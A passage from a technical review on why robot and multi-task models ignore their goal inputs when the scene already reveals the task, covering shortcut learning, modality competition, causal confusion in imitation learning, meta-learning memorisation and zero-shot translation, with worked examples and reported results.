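The disagreement arises because the theorem concerns whether rescaling a feature changes the shape of the learned function once its overall size has been normalised. In the theorem's setting, a linear network can learn only one shape, so rescaling cannot change it. Within that shape, a feature's contribution still grows with the square of its amplification. For two equally predictive features with a size ratio of 3:1, the contributions are 9:1, as in the example.

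Linear models also showed little bias in the experiments, probably for a different reason. Each feature was sometimes wrong, so one set of weights was better than all others. Tripling an input cuts its best weight to a third, so a fully trained linear model makes the same predictions as before. When the cues are completely redundant, no single set of weights is best, and the size of each cue determines which set training reaches.

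More recent work suggests that a cue's availability is not fully separate from its predictivity. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) links shortcuts to the patterns a network learns fastest, as determined by the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how training changes a network's outputs. In its experiments, strengthening the correlation between the shortcut and the correct label also raised the shortcut's measured availability. A scene that predicts the goal more reliably may therefore also become easier for the network to learn to use. The paper also reports that its measure can miss a shortcut when another one, learned earlier, is present.

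### When images and text compete

A robot policy receives its two cues through different channels, which the theories so far do not represent. *Modality Competition* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) studies a classifier with a single-layer encoder for each modality, or kind of input, such as images or text. The classifier adds the encoders' outputs. The paper proves that training the encoders jointly can reach zero training error while one of them learns its features poorly.

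The outcome depends on small differences at the start. Let Γ measure how well the best-placed unit in an encoder matches the pattern it needs to detect. Early in training, each step changes Γ approximately as

Γ ← Γ + ηA Γ^(q−1)

where η is the step size, A is roughly constant and q is at least 3. Growth therefore accelerates as Γ rises. If q is 3, A is the same for both encoders and their values start at 0.010 and 0.011, the second reaches 1 when the first has only reached about 0.1. The loss then falls, and the slower encoder stays near its starting level until training has almost converged.

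A network is more likely to rely on the stronger signal, but there is a real chance it will rely on the weaker one, however large the difference. Which signal it relies on is determined separately for each class, so a policy could learn to use the instruction for one task and the scene for another. That would fit the lopsided results for π0.5 with the soup and the salad dressing, though the theorem doesn't establish that this is the cause.

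Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a network that classifies items from their images and text. A network that used only the better modality outperformed one trained on both. For some classes, such as "fabric" and "business", the image encoder from joint training scored zero, although an encoder trained on images alone had some success. In other classes the text encoder lost out, so vision has no automatic advantage when the two compete.

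The theorem is weaker than "fails to learn" might suggest, because it guarantees only that the losing encoder's error is at least 1/K for K classes, which an encoder could meet by missing one class entirely. It also assumes data in which one modality is occasionally insufficient, so the cues are not completely redundant. A VLA usually mixes image and text throughout a large transformer instead of adding two separate outputs at the end, as the theorem's model does.

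The proofs make different assumptions about the network and the data:

| Result | Network covered by the proof | Loss | Are the cues completely redundant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues: more widely separated inputs get larger gradients | Linear, first step only | Squared error | They can be |
| Shah and colleagues: the simplest feature dominates | One hidden ReLU layer with fixed output weights | Hinge loss, which is zero beyond a set margin | Yes |
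| Pezeshki and colleagues: a strong feature starves a weak one | Very wide, treated as linear in its parameters | Cross-entropy with a weight penalty | No, each feature dominates in different examples |
| Hermann and colleagues: ReLU networks favour available features | Very wide, one hidden layer, with an approximate kernel | Kernel regression | No, both features are noisy |
| Huang and colleagues: one modality's encoder loses | Two one-layer encoders with summed outputs | Cross-entropy | Almost |

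Only Shah and colleagues' theorem covers a nonlinear network with two completely redundant cues. None of the proofs covers a pretrained transformer that learns from robot demonstrations, so these theories offer plausible mechanisms for VLAs but don't predict their behavior.

### Isn't a task number simpler than an image?

If networks tend to rely on simple cues, they should use the task number and ignore the picture. A single threshold separates task 1 from task 2, whereas recognising a hob from its pixels takes many layers. There are three main replies to this objection, and each has limits.

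One reply is that the goal may be simple but following it is not. Suppose the kettle and the cup swap sides at random. Let p be +1 when the kettle is on the left and −1 when it is on the right, and let g be +1 for "lift the kettle" and −1 for "lift the cup". The robot should reach left when g × p is +1 and right when it is −1. No weighted sum of g and p gives this answer, because changing the goal reverses the correct direction for a given p. The network has to combine the two nonlinearly, which makes the goal less available in the sense of Hermann and colleagues. If each training scene contains only the object named in the goal, the robot can reach for whatever is there. If that object also never moves, the network can map the scene directly to a fixed movement.

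This explanation works well for scenes with a single object, but less well when both objects are always present. A rule that picks the kettle at the hob then has to combine the hob with the kettle's position, just as a rule based on the goal has to combine the goal with that position. If the objects never move, the goal can trigger a fixed movement as directly as the scene can, which is the instruction-keyed lookup described earlier. The need to combine inputs explains why a policy may fail to find the named object, but not always why the scene, rather than the instruction, determines the movement. The robot needs the image anyway to place its gripper accurately, so training has to develop the visual pathway whether or not the goal is redundant, which may help explain the reliance on the scene.

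A second reply is that an image usually produces far more of a VLA's input tokens than a short instruction does, but the number of tokens is a poor measure of a cue's strength. A transformer's attention mechanism can give one word more weight than hundreds of image patches, many of which show only a blank wall. Quantity can still matter. In the two-cue example, a hundred equal copies of the scene cue would supply 99% of the output. The experiments with larger shapes and backgrounds also suggest that the space a feature occupies matters, but they compared parts of an image with each other, not images with words.

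The third reply is that the network's visual features are pretrained, so a hob may already be easy to detect when robot training begins. Hermann and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks tended to rely on whichever of two equally predictive features was easier to read from the network before training. If so, the number of layers between the pixels and the hob matters less than it seems to, because most of the learning needed to detect the hob happened in pretraining.

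A head start can also favour the goal. If the two-cue model begins with a goal weight of 0.5 and a scene weight of zero, squared-error training ends with the goal supplying 0.55 of the output and the scene 0.45. The goal then narrowly outweighs the scene when they conflict, even though the scene cue is three times as large. VLAs also start with pretrained language features, so a sentence might have an advantage that a newly added task number lacks. The LIBERO comparison of goal encodings can't show whether it does, because it measured only how well policies completed their usual tasks. A test that put each kind of goal in conflict with the scene would show whether a sentence's pretrained meaning increases its influence relative to the scene.

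## What does causal confusion in imitation learning explain, and what does it leave out?

Before VLAs existed, researchers training cars and simulated robots by imitation noticed that giving a policy more information could make it perform worse. A common explanation is causal confusion, in which an imitator relies on inputs that correlate with the expert's actions but don't cause them. This seems to describe a robot that reads its task from the scene. However, the policies in the classic examples can do without the misleading inputs, while a robot needs to see the scene to do any task.

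### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Two policies learn to drive from the same recordings of a human driver. One sees the windscreen and the dashboard, and the other sees the same view with the dashboard covered. Both fit the recordings, but only the policy with the covered dashboard drives well. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the policy that can see it learns to brake when the light is on. This rule is nearly always right in the recordings, because a driver who is braking in one frame is usually still braking in the next. On the road, the rule can't make the car start braking, because the light comes on only when the car is already braking.

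Testing on more recordings of the same driver would not reveal the mistake, because the driver's previous action also sets the light in those recordings. The correlation breaks only when the policy drives and its own actions set the light.

To reproduce the effect, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the inputs of five standard tasks. These were two control problems, MountainCar and the one-legged robot Hopper, and three Atari games, where a small number on the screen showed the previous action. All the policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but those that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward, or never earned it. In Pong, the policy that saw the number predicted the expert's actions better than the policy that didn't, but played worse.

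*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* reports the same pattern in an earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, set in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that was also given the car's recent path predicted held-out actions better than one that wasn't, with a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99 (lower is better). But it drove about half as far, needed 2.9 interventions against 1.3, and had 6.5 collisions against 3.4, although the collision counts varied widely.

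### Searching over causal graphs

The remedy in the 2019 paper treats the observation X as a list of n separate factors, each of which either influences the expert or doesn't. A causal graph G is then a list of n ones and zeros, and there are 2ⁿ possible graphs. A single network learns a policy for each of them:

π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

The symbol ⊙ means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry, so a zero in G removes the corresponding factor from the network's input. Training draws G at random, so the network learns to choose actions using any subset of the factors. For a car that observes only a pedestrian and a brake light, this gives four policies, which use both factors, only the pedestrian, only the light, or neither.

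The recordings can't show which graph is right, because a policy that uses the light also predicts well. The algorithm therefore collects new evidence. It can run the policies for different graphs and record the total reward of each episode, or it can find the situations where the policies disagree most and ask the expert what to do there. It then fits a linear model that estimates how much each factor helps, and selects the most probable graph. Trying every graph would be impossible, since the 50 factors used for the Atari game UpNDown allow about 10¹⁵ of them.

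On MountainCar and Hopper, running the policies identified the correct graph and removed most of the performance gap within tens of episodes. On the Atari games, the same method matched the unconfounded policies in Pong and UpNDown and improved performance in Enduro, but expert queries didn't help.

The method also needs disentangled factors, meaning each number describes one thing. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's three inputs together with a rotation, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with policy runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

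De Haan and colleagues also show why recordings alone are not enough to identify what causes an expert's actions. A standard test for causes checks whether a factor still carries information about the action once the previous state and action are known. In MountainCar, the two true causes shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits with the expert's action, and the nuisance factor shared 0.65. After conditioning on the past, all three fell below 0.03 bits, because the past nearly determines the present. They note that goals have the same problem because they stay constant throughout an episode. The test could therefore miss the goal's influence on an expert who follows it exactly.

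### The copycat problem

According to *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020), the most common form of causal confusion is a policy repeating the expert's previous action. For example, an expert driver waiting at a red light brakes at every step until the light turns green, then accelerates at every step afterwards. A policy that copies the previous action is wrong only once, when the light changes, so it would be 99% accurate on a recording of 100 steps. But when driving the car itself, it would keep repeating its own braking and never drive off. This can happen even if the previous action isn't given as an input, because two consecutive camera frames can reveal it.

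To detect copying, Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine. In all six simulated robots they tested, the imitator's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. On Hopper, the squared error was 0.0011 for the imitator and 0.0086 for the expert. A two-legged walker fell because it kept its right knee extended, and some of the running robots never started moving.

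The previous action is also good evidence about the next one, so discarding all information about it would hurt the policy. Wen and colleagues train the policy against an adversary, a second network that tries to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features. Because the adversary also receives the correct next action, the policy only has to remove information about the previous action that the next action doesn't already provide. On Hopper, this increased prediction error on expert data about tenfold but raised the reward from 293 to 683. Also limiting how much information the features carry raised the reward to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert. On the humanoid robot, the full method earned only 671, compared with 4,963 for the expert.

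These experiments also show that extra information can help. Ordinary cloning scored higher with two frames than with one on five of the six robots, because a single frame doesn't show how fast a robot is moving. Since the history is both useful and misleading, it resembles the scene in front of a robot arm more closely than the brake light does.

*Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026) reports a case in which the policy also received a goal. A simulated drone learned to fly through forests from about 5.5 million frames of expert flight. Its median error on held-out expert frames was 0.02 metres per second, yet it failed all 60 test missions. Replacing the drone's previous command with one from another frame changed the policy's output by a median of 0.85 metres per second, while replacing the image or the goal changed it by 0.01. The expert had already used the goal to choose the previous command, so the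 policy could predict the next one without using the goal.

Withholding the last command didn't fix this, because the policy began copying its measured velocity instead. Lee then used DAgger, a method in which the expert labels the situations the learner gets into. The success rate rose to 21.1%, but the policies still copied the last command on expert frames. The evidence comes from one simulator and one training run per method.

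### Hiding objects and randomising the start

Later remedies are meant to avoid the search over graphs. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) introduces OREO, which randomly hides whole objects during training. An image-compression network first assigns each patch of the image one of 512 codes, and similar objects, such as the paddles in Pong, tend to share a code. OREO then drops each code with a probability of one half, which removes every patch that has it. Because any one object is often missing, the policy has to learn to use others as well.

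On 27 Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen, OREO raised the mean score from 73.2% with ordinary cloning to 105.6%, where 0% is random play and 100% is a human's score. The median rose less, from 44.1% to 51.2%. In a driving simulator, success on routes with one turn rose from 43% to 70%. OREO only spreads the policy's reliance among objects and doesn't determine which of them influence the expert.

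*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that tries to identify the misleading factors without rewards or expert queries. It uses the first moment of an episode, before any action has had an effect. If the experimenters choose the starting state at random, no earlier event can make a nuisance factor correlate with that state. For each factor in the observation, the algorithm checks whether any state variable, such as the angle of a pole, is statistically related both to that factor at the start and to the expert's next few actions. If so, the algorithm keeps the factor as a possible cause. Otherwise, it masks the factor throughout training.

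Given enough episodes, the algorithm provably won't mask a factor that the expert uses. The proof assumes, among other things, that every starting state can occur. The experiments used CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, and Reacher, where a two-jointed arm reaches for a dot. Each image contained a coloured mark that revealed the previous action. In learning curves averaged over five runs, the masked policies did much better than ordinary cloning. On CartPole, they did nearly as well as policies for which the researchers had covered the mark by hand. A gap remained on Reacher, probably because the image encoder did not separate the factors cleanly.

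More recent methods use other kinds of evidence or learn the graph along with the policy. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people look to guide the policy's attention, and adding it to OREO improves OREO's results. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) learns a causal graph inside a transformer policy. The resulting policy outperformed both the original policy and one trained with randomised scenes. Its image encoder produces 153,600 numbers, far too many to test every graph. For driving, *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes methods that hide the car's past positions in half of the training examples or penalise features that reveal past actions. Lee tried similar random hiding on the drone, but the copying continued.

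Causal confusion may also not fully explain the original observations. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) still count the harm from giving policies history as input among the puzzles of imitation learning. They also list the strong effect of the choice of input features, which doesn't necessarily shrink with more data.

### A nuisance cue and a scene that leaks the goal

| | Brake light | Scene that reveals the goal |
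|---|---|---|
| Does it influence the expert's action? | No | Yes, the expert has to see where the object is |
| Why does it predict the action? | The expert's previous action switched it on | The collectors always requested the same task in that scene |
| What breaks the correlation? | The policy's own driving | A new pairing of scene and goal |
| How does the problem show? | Low training loss but poor driving | Low training loss and good performance, until someone requests a different task |
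| What happens if you remove it? | The policy drives better | The robot can't locate the object |

Two experiments with VLAs support the last row. Xie and Alanwar degraded the camera image on LIBERO-Goal, where the scene doesn't reveal the task, and the policy's completion rate on the instructed task fell from 97% to 11%. *LA4VLA* (2026) replaced the image with a mismatched one from the same scene. Opposite instructions then no longer produced clearly different movements, so the policy did not start relying on the instruction when the image became unhelpful.

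A search over causal graphs wouldn't solve the problem either. The correct graph for the kettle robot includes both the scene and the instruction, because the expert uses both, but a policy with that graph can still be wrong. Four rules fit the kettle and cup recordings, and two of them depend on both inputs yet always choose the same object when scene and goal disagree. De Haan and colleagues prove that a policy must have the right graph to respond correctly to every intervention, but having the right graph doesn't guarantee correct responses. The kettle robot may combine two necessary inputs wrongly, which is a different error from the brake-light policy's use of an input it should ignore.

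Deletion can still help with parts of the scene that the expert doesn't use. If an encoder represented the hob separately from the objects, masking the hob would remove one cue to the task without hiding the kettle. The same applies to wall colour, and to camera view if the robot can still locate objects without it. But in LIBERO-Object the arrangement of the objects identifies the task, and the gripper needs some of the same positions to reach its target. Under its assumptions, the algorithm of Pfrommer and colleagues would correctly keep those positions, so the policy could still identify the task from the scene instead of the goal input.

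Hiding objects at random, as OREO does, might make the instruction more useful. When the kettle is missing from the picture, the words "lift the kettle" can help the policy predict the expert's movement. But the policy can't see where the kettle is, so it might learn to associate the words with a typical kettle-lifting movement instead of finding the object. If the hob is still visible, the policy can also infer the task from that. The Atari and driving experiments don't show whether OREO would improve instruction following.

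The two ways of choosing a graph also need changes. If the candidate policies were run on familiar pairs of scene and goal, those that follow the scene and those that follow the goal would both get full reward. Expert queries are more promising, because these policies would act differently when told to "lift the cup" at the hob, and the expert's answer would be a disambiguating example. However, the algorithm collects its queries by running the policies, which doesn't create new instructions, so someone has to supply the conflicting one.

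*Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this kind of intervention with a garden sprinkler that normally runs according to the season. Setting the sprinkler by hand breaks its link to the season, just as data collectors would break the link between scene and goal by setting the goal independently.

Randomising the starting state can do this, provided the state includes the goal. In the Reacher experiment it does, because the target dot's position is a state variable. If every starting state can occur, then every target can occur with every arm position, which is the positivity condition. Randomising only the kettle's position would not meet this condition, because the instruction would never vary.

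When the demonstrations pair each starting state with every goal in this way, ordinary cloning encourages the policy to use the goal at the first decision, even without a mask. The policy could still ignore a change of instruction midway through the task, as π0 and π0.5 did with the two bowls.

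## Do multi-task and meta-learning systems ignore their task labels?

Meta-learning trains a model on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few worked examples. The examples specify the task, so they are the model's goal input, and the question it must answer is its scene. If the question alone reveals the task, the model can reach a low loss without using the examples, but it then does badly on tasks it hasn't seen. Researchers formally defined this failure in 2019. The same problem can arise in multi-task robot learning, where the goal input is often a task number, and in machine translation, where it is a tag for the target language.

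### Worked examples that a model can do without

*Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin et al., 2019) describes a model that estimates how far an object on a table is turned from its standard position. Each object is a separate task. The model is given pictures of the object labelled with the correct angles, then estimates the angle in another picture of the same object. It needs the labelled pictures to work out a new object's standard position. But if it trains on only 50 objects, it can learn to recognise each one and memorise its standard position.

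Tasks are mutually exclusive if no single function of the question can solve them all. Benchmarks for learning image classes from a few examples usually ensure this by shuffling the labels, so that dogs are class 1 in one task and class 2 in another. The pose tasks are not mutually exclusive, and shuffling isn't always possible. For example, Yin and colleagues describe a system that recommends drugs from a patient's symptoms and medical history. Its designers can't shuffle which drugs treat which symptoms to make it use the history.

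They define complete memorisation as

I(ŷ; D | x, θ) = 0

where x is the question, D the worked examples, θ the model's weights and ŷ its answer. The earlier quantity I(A; G | S) measured how much the goal could add in the data, whereas this one measures how much a trained model's answers depend on it. The choice of tasks matters. On the 50 training objects, a model that used the examples perfectly would also score zero, because the examples for a given object always imply the same standard position. Only new objects separate the two kinds of model.

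### Penalising what the network stores

A model that ignores the examples must store every object's standard position in its weights, while a model that uses them can work out the position each time. Yin and colleagues therefore penalise information from the other two sources, the question and the weights. They don't maximise I(ŷ; D | x, θ) directly because that would require averaging over every set of examples that could accompany a question, which is intractable.

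Their first method passes the question through a noisy internal code z and minimises

loss + β · KL( q(z | x, θ) ‖ r(z) )

Here q is the distribution of the code for a given question, r is a standard normal distribution and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence measures how far q is from r, and its average is an upper bound on the information the code carries about the question. The method sometimes fails, and Yin and colleagues suspect this is because the network computes its memorised answer before the bottleneck and passes on only that answer, which takes few bits.

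The second method penalises the weights. The network draws each weight from a normal distribution with a learned mean μ and standard deviation σ, and pays a penalty of

β · ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

The penalty is zero when μ is 0 and σ is 1, which makes the weight pure noise. With β at 1, a weight with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 adds a penalty of about 2.3 nats, or 3.3 bits. Training therefore favors precise weights only where they lower the loss by more than they add to the penalty. The penalty doesn't apply to the weights that adapt to the examples, so it doesn't limit how complex the processing of the examples can be.

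A theorem in the paper bounds the error on new tasks by the training error plus a term that grows with the penalty. The bound is of little use in practice. With 50 training tasks, it exceeds 1, the highest possible error rate, once the unscaled penalty passes about 100. Only about forty weights as precise as the one above are needed to reach that penalty.

Experiments with two common methods on 15 new objects provide better evidence. MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) learns starting weights that a few gradient steps on the examples can adapt, while a conditional neural process feeds a summary of the examples to a predictor. Penalising the weights lowered MAML's squared error from 5.39 to 2.26 and the neural process's from 8.48 to 2.89. The angles ranged from 0 to 10, so always guessing 5 would give an error of about 8.3 if they were evenly spread. The neural process without the penalty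 was therefore no better than a constant guess. Ordinary weight decay on all its weights reduced its error only to 6.86.

Different runs could end in memorisation or in proper use of the examples. The runs that memorised had lower training error, presumably because a memorised position is more exact than one estimated from a few pictures. So the loss favoured memorisation, unlike in the idealised case, where both solutions fit perfectly and have the same loss.

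The researchers also removed the label shuffling from two image benchmarks. On Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, MAML scored 7.8% when choosing among 20 characters after one example of each, where chance is 5%. The weight penalty raised this to 83.3%. On MiniImagenet, with five classes of photograph, the penalty raised accuracy from 26.3% to 43.6%, but picking the most similar example gave 41.1%. Without the penalty, MAML was highly accurate on the training tasks even before adapting to the examples. With the penalty, its accuracy at that point was near chance, so it had to learn the labels from the examples.

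### Making the tasks conflict

Rajendran, Irpan and Jang (2020), in *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation*, change the data instead of restricting the network. Ordinary data augmentation changes only the input, so a rotated photograph of a dog keeps the label "dog". Their method instead draws a random key ε for each task and applies it to the answers, both those in the worked examples and the one the model has to predict. In pose prediction, the key might add 0.5 to every angle. The same picture then has different correct answers in different tasks, and the model can work out the key only from the examples.

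If each altered answer to a given question corresponds to exactly one combination of key and original answer, then

H(Y′ | X) = H(Y | X) + H(ε)

where X is the question, Y the original answer and Y′ the altered one. Suppose the picture fully determined the original answer and there are four equally likely keys. The uncertainty rises from zero to two bits, and only the examples can remove it. For a robot, the equivalent would be to raise H(A | S), the uncertainty about the action that remains after seeing the scene.

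A comparison on Mini-ImageNet separates the effect of conflicting labels from that of greater variety. MAML scored 30.2% when the classes came in fixed groups of five with fixed labels. Shuffling the labels within the same groups raised this to 42.7%, and forming new groups at random raised it to 46.0%, so most of the gain came from the conflicting labels. Two methods that classify by similarity to the examples gained nothing from shuffled labels, because their design already requires the examples, but new groups improved them by about 5 and 6 points. Their lower scores with fixed groups must therefore come from a lack of variety, though Rajendran and colleagues treat them as the same problem as MAML's.

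Their pose results also show that excessive regularisation accounted for part of the original failure of Yin and colleagues' MAML baseline. Removing its weight decay reduced the error from 5.39 to 3.74. Adding random keys reduced it further, to 2.34, about as low as with the weight penalty.

Fixed labels don't always lead to memorisation. On a five-way version of Omniglot, MAML with early stopping scored 98.1% with fixed labels and 98.7% with shuffled ones. The fixed-label score is far above the 7.8% on the 20-way version, although the two experiments also formed their tasks differently. Rajendran and colleagues attribute the good result to sufficient training data.

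Researchers have kept proposing remedies for tasks they can't make mutually exclusive. *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava, 2021) rewards a model for forming different summaries, or different adapted weights, for different tasks, and reports an accuracy gain of about 36% on Omniglot. However, a network's task summaries can differ without its answers depending on them. *Perturbing the Gradient for Alleviating Meta Overfitting* (Gogoi, Tiwari and Verma, 2024) adds random noise to the gradient to steer training away from the memorising solution, and reports better generalisation on simple curves and image classification. This assumes that training can reach another good solution, since the loss still favours memorising.

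### Task numbers in robot learning

A model can use the task number as a shortcut and ignore its other inputs. Yin and colleagues trained models to fit sine waves of different heights from a few points, but also supplied a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the height. Both meta-learning methods solved the problem easily without the vector, but when given it, they learned to rely on it and ignore the points. When the vector was random at test time, the conditional neural process had a squared error of about 0.9, which the weight penalty reduced to about 0.1. The models probably relied on the vector because looking up a height is easier than inferring it from points. A robot policy has to process the scene even when it is given a task number, so the outcome could be different.

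Meta-World, a simulated benchmark of 50 tasks for a single robot arm, is a natural place to test whether learners ignore their task labels. *Meta-World* (2019) gave multi-task learners a one-hot task number with each observation. Removing or shuffling this number would show how much success depends on it. Few direct results of this kind exist for MT10 and MT50, the multi-task sets of 10 and 50 tasks, so the evidence comes mainly from how researchers have designed their experiments.

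The observations contain several clues to the task. *Meta-World+* (2025) describes each observation as a list of 39 numbers, with the same layout for every task. The list holds the positions and orientations of up to two objects, the same values from the previous step, and the goal's coordinates. If there is only one object, the entries for the second are zero, which distinguishes some tasks from others. But the list doesn't identify the objects, so the same coordinates could belong to a door or a drawer. According to *QMP* (2023), the tasks in MT10 involve different objects but overlapping observations. The task number is therefore probably redundant for some observations and necessary for others.

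Several researchers have deliberately removed clues to the task. *QMP* also uses a modified environment with a door and a drawer in the same scene, and leaves out the previous step so that policies can't easily infer the task. Movement may reveal the task here, as it did for the robot with two bowls. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Exploratory Task Clustering* (2023) picks two plate-sliding tasks because their arm and objects start in the same positions, which reveals less about the task. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the second version of Meta-World put rewards on a more consistent scale, partly to avoid leaking the task's identity. These changes don't measure how much a policy relies on the clues.

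Researchers studying adaptation now often withhold the task label. The 2026 zero-shot paper also sets the goal coordinates to zero, so the agent has to infer both the task and the goal by interacting with the environment. *MATE* (2026) withholds the task's identity on ML10, a set of Meta-World tasks for meta-learning, but its agent still sees object and goal positions. Task numbers are still used in multi-task and continual learning. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) hides the goal coordinates on MT10 but gives one of its agents a ten-digit one-hot task number.

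A system fails without its goal input when nothing else distinguishes the tasks. In *LILA* (2021), a user steers a robot arm with a simple controller, and language determines what the controller's movements do. A version without language, trained on 100 demonstrations of four tasks, had a success rate of 0%. The controller had only one dimension of movement, so the user couldn't have specified the task with it.

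Removing words from an instruction can also lower a policy's success for reasons unrelated to their meaning. In *Investigating the Role of Instruction Variety and Task Difficulty in Robotic Manipulation* (2024), hiding the words of an instruction lowered success more than hiding the pictures of objects that it also contained. Replacing the words with nonsense was less harmful than hiding them, so the drop from hiding them doesn't show that the policies relied on what the words meant.

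Liu and colleagues' LIBERO comparison changed the form of the task label but never removed it, so it can't show how much the policy needed the label. Chen, Yang and colleagues tested this more directly with a goal-blind experiment.

Training on a single task makes any task label redundant, and some objectives then erase it. In *Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning Based on Feature Embedding Spaces*, Imagawa, Hiraoka and Tsuruoka (2021) train an encoder to summarise the task from an agent's experience, and a decoder to predict rewards and next states from the summary. The loss penalises summaries that differ from a default distribution. If the decoder trains on one new task for long enough, it can predict rewards and next states without the summary. The encoder then minimises the loss by always producing the default, so Imagawa and colleagues freeze the encoder when training on a new task.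 Yin and colleagues' penalty has the opposite effect, because it limits how much information the network can get from anything except the worked examples.

### A translation system that ignores its language tag

The same failure is easier to see in multilingual translation, because a program can detect which language the system has written. *Improved Zero-shot Neural Machine Translation via Ignoring Spurious Correlations* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) studies systems that receive a source sentence and a tag for the target language. In its main experiments, every training pair has English on one side. A German sentence always comes with an English translation, so its tag is redundant. The system needs the tag only for English sentences, which can come with German, French or Spanish translations.

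A multilingual translation system can learn to follow the target-language tag for English sentences and still ignore it for German ones, if the German sentences in training were only ever translated into English. In the same way, a robot can follow instructions at the hob but always lift the cup at the table. Asking the system to translate German into French, a direction missing from training, is a conflict test, because a system that ignores the tag will write English instead.

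Gu and colleagues measured I(i; z), the mutual information between the source language i and the output language z, which a separate program identified. They requested the different target languages for each source language, so a system that always followed the tag would score zero. As I(i; z) rose during training, translation quality fell in the directions the system had not been trained on. In the Chinese translation of one Russian sentence, English words appeared at later checkpoints and eventually replaced all the Chinese.

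The system first followed the tag and later stopped, which doesn't match the simplest account of gradient starvation. In the linear model with two cues, the larger cue dominated from the first step and the ratio never changed. The shortcut may have taken longer to learn, or the system may have lost a skill that training never rewarded for Russian sentences. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

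Testing only the trained directions did not reveal the problem. Systems with different training settings performed about equally well on those directions but very differently on the untrained ones. For example, a larger batch size made performance on the untrained directions collapse. Performance on the untrained directions often fell while the trained ones were still improving, so choosing the checkpoint with the best score on the trained directions could select a system that did worse on the untrained ones.

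One remedy is to pretrain the part of the network that produces the translation. Before normal training, Gu and colleagues trained it with the source sentence replaced by zeros, so only the tag indicated which language to write. The other remedy is to create the missing language pairs by back-translation. For Spanish–French, a system translates either the English or the French side of an English–French pair into Spanish. The synthetic Spanish is then used as the source and the original French as the target. Each source language now occurs with every target language, so the tag is no longer redundant.

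The scores below are BLEU averages over the untrained directions. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Europarl (German, Spanish, French) | MultiUN (Arabic, Russian, Chinese) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 29.4 | 15.0 |
| With pretraining | 32.6 | 30.6 |
| With direct back-translation | 33.4 | 37.1 |
| Translating through English with two models | 31.5 | 37.6 |
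| Training on real pairs in every direction | 34.4 | 36.8 |

On MultiUN, standard training still averaged 44.5 in the trained directions, so the low score wasn't due to poor translation in general. Pretraining raised Russian to Chinese from 14.9 to 43.3, but Chinese to Russian only from 12.8 to 19.9. With back-translation, Chinese to Russian reached 30.8, slightly above the score from training on real pairs. Pretraining therefore helped, but less reliably than back-translation, which supplied data in which the tag mattered.

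In another experiment, the system trained only on Spanish–English and French–German pairs, so each source language had a single target and the tag was completely redundant. Standard training still averaged about 24 BLEU in the four untrained directions tested, compared with about 36 for training on real pairs. A system that always produced the usual language could hardly have scored that well, so this one must have followed the tag at least some of the time. Checkpoint selection may have helped, since it favoured checkpoints that still produced fluent text in the requested language.

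These scores come from small networks that Gu and colleagues trained from scratch in 2019, so they don't measure how often current language models ignore a requested language. But the statistical problem also arises in newer networks whenever the training data pair each source language with only one target language.

### New tasks and new combinations

In all three fields, a test must break the link between the two inputs to show which one the model uses, but the tests differ in what they require.

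| | Meta-learning | Task labels in robot learning | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal input | Worked examples | A number or sentence | A language tag |
| What can reveal the task | The question | Objects, movement, sometimes rewards | The source language |
| What a revealing test changes | The task is new | A familiar scene gets another goal | Familiar languages form a new pair |
| How strong is the evidence that models ignore the goal input? | Strong, from controlled experiments | Mostly indirect for task numbers | Strong, from the language of the output |
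| How to create the missing cases | Shuffle labels or add a random key | Perform other tasks in the same scene | Translate existing sentences |

The meta-learning test is harder in one respect, because memorising the training objects doesn't help with a new one. A translation system has already been trained on both languages and only has to combine them in a new way, like a robot asked to lift a familiar cup at a familiar hob for the first time. Partial success is therefore more likely in translation and robotics, and a failure there is easier to attribute to the system's choice of task.

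Creating the missing cases also takes much less work outside robotics. Shuffling labels takes almost none, and back-translation needs only computing time and a system that already translates reasonably well. Gu and colleagues produced their direct back-translations with the pretrained system, which was less prone to ignoring the tag. A robot policy that ignores its instructions can't supply its own missing demonstrations this way, because it would perform the usual task again.

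## How do robot policies behave when the scene predicts the instruction?

Many layouts in LIBERO always come with the same instruction, like a German sentence that always comes with an English translation. LIBERO also has one layout that ten instructions share, so researchers can compare how a policy behaves in each case.

### Training without the instruction

Chen, Yang and colleagues trained their small policy on all 40 tasks of the four LIBERO suites, then trained a goal-blind version on the same recordings. On LIBERO-Goal, success fell from 95.8% with the instruction to 9.2% without it. Success fell by at most 11.2 points on each of the other suites, so the goal-blind policy still averaged at least 67% over all four. OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter VLA that receives the instruction, averages 76.5%.

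The 9.2% is about what guessing would give. Without the goal, the most a policy can learn is the mixture of everything the experts did in that scene:

p(a | s) = Σ_g p(a | s, g) · p(g | s)

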